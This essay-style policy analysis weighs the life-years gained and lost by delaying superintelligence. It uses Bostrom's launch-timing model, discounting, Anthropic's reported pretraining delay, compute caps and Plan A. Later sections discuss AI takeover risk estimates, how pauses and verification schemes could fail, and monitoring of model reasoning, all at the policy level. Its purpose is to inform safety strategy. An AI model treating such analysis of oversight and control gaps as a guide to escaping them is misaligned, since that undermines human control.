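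Not all sick people are willing to gamble. McNeil and colleagues found in 1978 that 12 of 14 lung cancer patients were risk-averse about survival over periods of up to 25 years. For many of them, radiation suited their preferences better than surgery, even though surgery offered a longer life expectancy. This choice is close to Bostrom's own example.

Health economists call the appeal of a chance of long survival "hope" and disagree about whether a treatment should get extra credit for it. *Incorporating risk preferences of patients in the valuation of immune checkpoint inhibitors*, a review of lung cancer treatments, lists several competing definitions of hope. Hope can change how people plan, and false hope can leave them worse off. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* describes an imaginary patient, Liza, who spends years in medical school because she hopes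 to be cured. If she then learns that she will die soon, she may wish she had spent the time with family and friends.

For AI, the surveys of cancer patients are best used as evidence about people who are already close to death. A typical person, with 45 years left, is more like the healthy people in the melanoma study and has far more to lose than a patient with two years left.

### What discounting does to the launch date

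Bostrom allows for the possibility that people value distant years less, either simply because those years come later or because people get less from each extra year the longer they live.

With a discount rate *δ*, the risk at which people should launch in his simplest timing model becomes

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *δ* + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the hazards before and after a successful launch and *r* is the speed of safety progress. With progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers this risk from 18.6% to 15.1%, so people wait longer. The reason is that the prize shrinks more than the stake. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as only 33 years, while the 40 years people have without superintelligence count as 18.

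The next table gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching. The last row adds Bostrom's allowance for the falling value of extra years.

| How people value later years | Without superintelligence | After success | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Discounted at 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| Discounted at 3%, life twice as good after success | 18 | 65 | 72% |
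| The same, with extra years worth less | 18 | 65 | 61% |

An ordinary discount rate lowers the 97% more than anything else in the table. It also strongly affects waiting times when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, people who don't discount should launch at once. Those who discount should wait three years at a rate of 1.5%, 29 years at 3% and 56 years at 5%.

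If life after success would be much better, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait before launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life after success is no better than now, but shortens it from 7.7 years to 5.7 if life is twice as good. Even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate should wait while the risk is above 34%, if it is still falling by 10% a year.

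### When each extra year is worth less than the last

Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that would double their remaining years if they won, as Bostrom points out. To allow for this, he measures the value of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years as

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

The curvature, *γ*, is zero if every year of life is worth the same. Bostrom mainly uses 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people value different lengths of life, and he also tries 0.15 and 0.35. At 0.26, doubling the length of a life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so people would refuse the coin toss.

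The table adds his assumptions one at a time, using his constant hazard of 2.5%. Realistic death rates would generally lengthen the waits.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 10% progress a year | 50% risk, 1% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | None |
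| Curvature of 0.26 as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Curvature usually delays the launch by less than two years when safety progress is 10% a year. It is also too mild to explain why most people would reject a large gamble on a very long life. Without discounting, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. At that curvature, a person with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a little over 100 years of life. The curvature would have to be between about 0.94 and 0.99 to bring the limit down to the 5% to 20% that Greenblatt attributes to common-sense concern for living people.

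Bostrom's way of applying curvature also favours waiting. He averages the years people would live if the launch succeeded, separately averages the years they would live if it failed, and then applies the curve to each average. Someone who dies of a heart attack while waiting therefore lowers an average only slightly, whereas a failed launch counts as a short life for everyone. If the curve were applied to each person's lifespan instead, an early death would count the same whatever its cause. For a 20% risk, 10% progress and no discounting or improvement in quality of life, the best wait would then be about 11 months, compared with about three years by Bostrom's method and eight months with no curvature.

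Using both discounting and curvature may also count the same attitude twice. Hammitt and Tunçel explain that discounting future life-years at a constant rate is enough to make a person risk-averse about the length of their life. Studies of how people value longer and shorter lives can pick up both attitudes, so the 0.26 may already include some discounting.

The surveys give only weak support for assuming that everyone discounts at 3%. Someone who discounted at that rate and otherwise valued all years equally would prefer the temporary programme to both lasting ones, but only 27% of the French respondents chose it over the constant programme. Their discount rates for delayed payments also varied widely, from below 1% to above 30% a year, with a median of about 5% and an average of 12%.

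### From extra days to extra centuries

In the main surveys, people valued between a week and six months of extra life, while Bostrom's calculations involve 1,400 extra years. At $523,000 a year, 1,400 years would be worth about $730 million to each person, far more than almost anyone could pay. The value of a statistical life year (VSLY) is a price for small changes, so it can't simply be multiplied by a thousand years.

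Attitudes to risk also change as the stakes grow. Delprat and colleagues (2015), whom Hammitt and Tunçel cite, asked more than 1,400 Americans aged 40 to 60 to choose between living to 80 for certain and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

| Gamble | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live to 70 or 90 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| Live to 65 or 95 | 59% | 22% | 19% |

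Moving each outcome by just five years turned an even split into a majority against gambling. A 40-year-old could lose every year of life after 40 if superintelligence is launched, so people probably wouldn't split evenly over a choice that large, as they did in the three-programme surveys. The trend is a reason to want a lower risk at launch, though it doesn't show how much lower.

People might, however, be more willing to gamble on a longer life if they expected to be healthy. Those in the American survey rated their present health at about 80 out of 100 and expected it to be about 60 at age 80, so their reluctance to gamble may partly reflect what they think old age is like. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would restore youthful health. But one reader of his paper argued that many people, religious or not, are repelled by the idea of biological immortality. For them, the extra centuries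 might be worth little even in perfect health.

How much these doubts matter depends on the discount rate. At 3%, about 95% of the value of a 1,400-year life expectancy comes from the first century, and a 200-year life expectancy would be worth almost 90% as much as the 1,400-year one. Whether people want to live for a thousand years therefore hardly matters if they discount at that rate. It does matter if they count all years equally, because nearly all of the benefit then comes from years far beyond any lifespan in these surveys.

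## How much risk real delays remove

Much of the dispute over delay concerns how long a measure postpones dangerous AI and how far the risk falls in the meantime. A recent case shows that a delay can be much shorter in practice than its official length.

### A six-week delay that lasts two or three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model's weights better against theft and to make the model better aligned, meaning more reliable in doing what people intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic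 also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low.

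Holding back the run for six weeks would delay dangerous AI by only days because Anthropic did not stop research and development. Its staff could keep testing algorithms and improving the later stages of training with existing models, and the January run can use what they learned. Dangerous AI would arrive six weeks later only if all progress towards it had to wait for this run. A delay of 2.5 days corresponds to a 6% slowdown in progress over the six weeks.

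Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be substantial commercially, since a rival could have the better product for that much longer, even if the research behind dangerous AI is delayed by only days.

### What 2.5 days are worth

If the risk is 10% and the delay doesn't change it, the delay gives each of 8.3 billion people a 10% chance of living 2.5 more days. That adds an expected 5.7 million life-years, somewhat more than a year of GiveWell's grants does.

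About 435,000 people die of ordinary causes in 2.5 days. With a 90% chance that AI goes well and would have saved them, an expected 392,000 of them lose their extra years because of the delay. The table shows how the balance depends on the number of years each would have gained.

| Extra years each person would have gained | Life-years lost | Net effect of the delay | Fall in risk that would cancel a loss |
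|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +5.7 million | – |
| 14.5 | 5.7 million | 0 | – |
| 20 | 7.8 million | −2.1 million | 0.0004 points |
| 1,400 | 548 million | −542 million | 0.0045 points |

Even with 1,400 years at stake, the delay does at least as much good as harm if it lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9955%, a reduction of one part in 2,200. Six weeks of extra security work and 100 more people on safety could plausibly achieve this, but nobody could detect such a small change. And Anthropic can directly reduce only the risk from its own models.

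Anthropic still got the full six weeks for safety work, although the world waits only 2.5 days longer for AI medicine. Even someone who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing should therefore expect few extra deaths from measures that give researchers much more time or help without moving the launch date much.

### Measures that delay AI for longer

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training each new frontier model it would not use that model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than a six-week halt, but it applies to every new model and directly limits how AI speeds up AI research. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence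 by 37 days. The estimated delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

A stricter proposal limits the computing power, or compute, that companies spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute this way. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year.

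The next table values each measure as pure postponement of an otherwise immediate 10% risk.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Life-years added | Ordinary deaths meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2.5 days | 5.7 million | 0.4 million |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 84 million | 6.4 million |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 286 million | 22 million |
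| 15% cap on compute for capability research | 1 year | 830 million | 64 million |

Without any fall in risk, the break-even point of about 14.5 extra years is the same for all four.

Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians of wide distributions from a model with very uncertain inputs. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

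Häggström thinks the 14-day promise is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85. He supposes that AI will reach a decisive level after six more generations of Anthropic's models, which would mean only 84 days of waiting in total.

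### Guesses about how far the risk falls

Many published estimates give the size of the risk but not how fast it would fall during a delay. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026). A year's delay could remove all of that risk or move it unchanged to the following year, and we can't tell which from his estimate.

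A few researchers have compared futures with and without a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes an international deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after a crude slowdown that only limits compute, and 20% with no slowdown.

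Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk vary with how much time and political support safety work gets. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk at 7% if strong international cooperation provides ten years for that work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

| Comparison | Bad outcome without the delay | With it | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
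| Well-run ten-year slowdown | 80% | 5% | 7.5 points |
| Crude ten-year slowdown | 80% | 50% | 3 points |
| Greenblatt's best and worst plans | 75% | 7% | 6.8 points |
| One-year pause in Gan's model | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

These figures are all estimates, and they don't all describe the same thing. Missing a "great future" includes outcomes other than extinction. Greenblatt's two plans differ in effort as well as time, so the full 68 points can't be attributed to delay. The 40% in the last row is the AI Futures Project's estimate, not a result of Gan's model, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) acknowledges that applying it to a one-year pause is a modelling assumption.

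Three of the four rows also rely on the AI Futures Project or one of Plan A's authors, and everyone who produced the estimates already thought the danger was high, so agreement among the estimates is weak evidence. Gan says that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

If the guesses are even roughly right, though, the case for delay is strong. At a risk of 75% to 80%, with 1,400 years at stake, delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The smallest fall in the table is about 30 times that.

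When the initial risk is lower, a delay must remove a much larger share of it to break even. One sceptic put the risk at 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would lower it meaningfully, because safety research depends on feedback from systems that people are still developing and using. That pause would have to remove about 0.67 percentage points, or a sixth of the risk, to break even. Another participant in the same debates guessed that a one-year delay around the arrival of AGI would achieve half as much as a ten-year delay and improve the chance of success by at least ten percentage points.

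Amodei has argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Larsen and Dean think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. These views are compatible, because a fall in risk from 75% to 40% would be a great reduction but would still leave the risk very high.

Safety work can also lower the risk without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that shifts compute from serving customers to safety research and leaves the compute for capability research unchanged, so new capabilities arrive on the same dates. Shifting the compute early cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Taking compute from capability research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.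 Like its predecessor, the model has to assume how productive safety research is, but it suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to delay may come from the extra research.

### Other dangers during the wait

Much like Binder's model, McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs the safety gained by delaying superintelligence against the longer exposure to other threats. McAleese concluded that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if the danger from AI is comparatively small.

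The sizes of the dangers are only a rough guide, because Binder's rule depends mainly on how fast the AI risk is falling. If all other causes carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a year of delay has to cut the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to offset that. Even the crude slowdown in the table easily cuts it by that much. Barnett's example of a ten-year delay that halves a 2% risk also removes 0.1 points a year, so it would roughly break even before counting any ordinary deaths. Over Anthropic's 2.5 days, the other dangers add only 0.0007 points of risk.

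McAleese also noted, as Bostrom did later, that the risk from AI might rise during a delay. People have since described in more detail how a pause could fail.

### Rivals who keep going

If one company stops alone, it delays the catastrophe only until the next company catches up. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

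A pause can raise the risk if it lets someone less careful launch first. Suppose the leader's system has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% risk. If a pause gives the rival a one-in-ten chance of overtaking, the average risk rises to 11%. The leader would have to lower its own risk to about 8.9% during the pause to bring the average back to 10%.

Supporters of pacing, or deliberately slowing the most advanced AI, think the United States has more room to slow down than a lead of a few months suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, the country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down now and speed up later. The argument is weaker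 if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its compute and American companies can't. Parrack considers both objections.

Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. That helps most while China is behind, because a rival that has caught up no longer needs to copy anyone.

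Even if both sides pause, they may not become equally safe. In one version of the *Agreements Have a Clock* model, both sides keep to a 36-month pause, but a 10.3% risk of catastrophe remains. The side that is behind accounts for 8.9 percentage points of that risk because its safety research is slower.

### Compute and algorithms that pile up

A pause can also make AI progress faster once it ends. Plan A would stop improvements in AI software from about 2030 but let companies keep building data centres, because more compute makes it possible to use safer, less efficient methods. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that world compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and this compute could be used to improve AI software if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion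 about five times faster.

| Deal collapses in | Growth in compute | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Unused algorithms would pile up too. Under the plan, companies publish their research and an international body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could immediately use all the banned methods.

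How much a higher risk after the pause matters depends on the original risk. If AI wouldn't lengthen lives, a ten-year pause leaves people alive today worse off when the risk rises from 10% to above about 13%. A sudden race with 10,000 times the compute could easily raise it that much. But if the original risk was above about 78%, no ten-year pause can reduce their remaining life-years on average, even if catastrophe is certain when it ends. Forethought makes the same point with a 99% risk, which a faster intelligence explosion could hardly make worse. People who think the risk is very high therefore have good reason to accept a fragile pause that optimists should refuse.

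Plan A proposes putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could quickly destroy the other's if it cheated. Inspectors would have to detect cheating within days or even hours. Forethought worries most that a government that caught its rival cheating would not destroy the rival's data centres. The government would lose its own in return, along with much of an economy that by then depended on them, and the cheater might already have copied its best models elsewhere.

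Forethought leans towards the opposite design, which stops the growth of compute and lets software improve slowly. Less would pile up, and governments could still add compute later. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, and the new methods could make a model's reasoning harder to read. Forethought is unsure which design is safer, and is still sympathetic to Plan A overall.

### Secret projects and less careful developers

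A pause can leave the most dangerous work to people who break the rules in secret. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a risk of about 20% that a secret project overtakes those keeping to the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act.

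Openness makes secret projects more dangerous but regulation better informed. The same essay estimates that publishing all training code would make 38% of capability progress available to secret projects, compared with 7% under tight secrecy. It would also give governments and the public about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with none under tight secrecy. Plan A accepts some loss of secrecy because it treats badly chosen safety rules as a serious danger in themselves.

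### Pauses that never end

Some opponents fear that a pause could become permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment, which depends on momentum, so a pause would probably scare investors away and superintelligence might never arrive.

For people who expect no life extension, a permanent pause would just prevent the catastrophe. But if the risk of catastrophe is 10% and avoiding it would add 1,400 years to the average person's life, each 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent lowers that person's life expectancy by about 12.6 years, almost as much as adding 0.9 percentage points to the risk. A pause that lowers the risk by five points would therefore reduce their life expectancy overall if it has more than about a 6% chance of never ending, even before counting the deaths while it lasts.

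The argument that the delay would be permanent is weaker than the argument that it would be long. wolajacy acknowledges that cheaper computer chips would still advance AI after investment stopped, but more slowly. That progress could take decades, and 30% of people alive today would die in the first 30 years.

A fixed end date, such as 2040, would reassure people who worry about a permanent ban, but the date could arrive before AI is safe. Lifland would rather prevent the development of dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. This condition guards against launching too soon, but it could keep a ban in place indefinitely.

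### International agreements and short pauses

An international agreement addresses the problem of rivals directly. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. Under his plan, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

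The countries would need to check each other's compute. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job their chips run, classify it as capability research or something else, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Companies could start before any law required it, so that competitors could believe a firm that promised to slow down. Classifying the jobs is the hard part because much safety research also makes AI more capable, and Larsen and Dean count such work as capability research.

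One of Plan A's authors gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. As a rough calculation, suppose the chance of a great future is 95% if the deal succeeds and 20% if it fails, the same as with no slowdown. The average is then 57.5%, so the deal improves the odds by 3.75 percentage points a year over the ten years, half as much as a slowdown that was certain to hold. If a collapse released so much stored-up compute that the chance after a failed deal was only 5%, the average would be 50%.

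*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that how people use a delay matters more than how long it lasts. Safety research done before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would have been mostly useless for current systems. Five years spent studying the right systems, with AI doing much of the research, could therefore achieve more than a ten-year pause that starts early. An agreement also lets companies use safer but less efficient methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning in readable text, without losing to a competitor. The essay concludes that a pause that comes too early or is badly run can do more harm than good, although even a crude one is probably better than nothing.

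This supports the late, short pause that Bostrom and Greenblatt favour, but someone has to be far enough ahead to take it. In Greenblatt's 2025 plans, a leading company acting alone has two to nine months to spend on safety, while the US government could secure one to three years. About 32 million people would die of ordinary causes during a six-month pause. If the risk is 10% and success would give everyone another 1,400 years of life, the pause would have to lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point to make up for those deaths.
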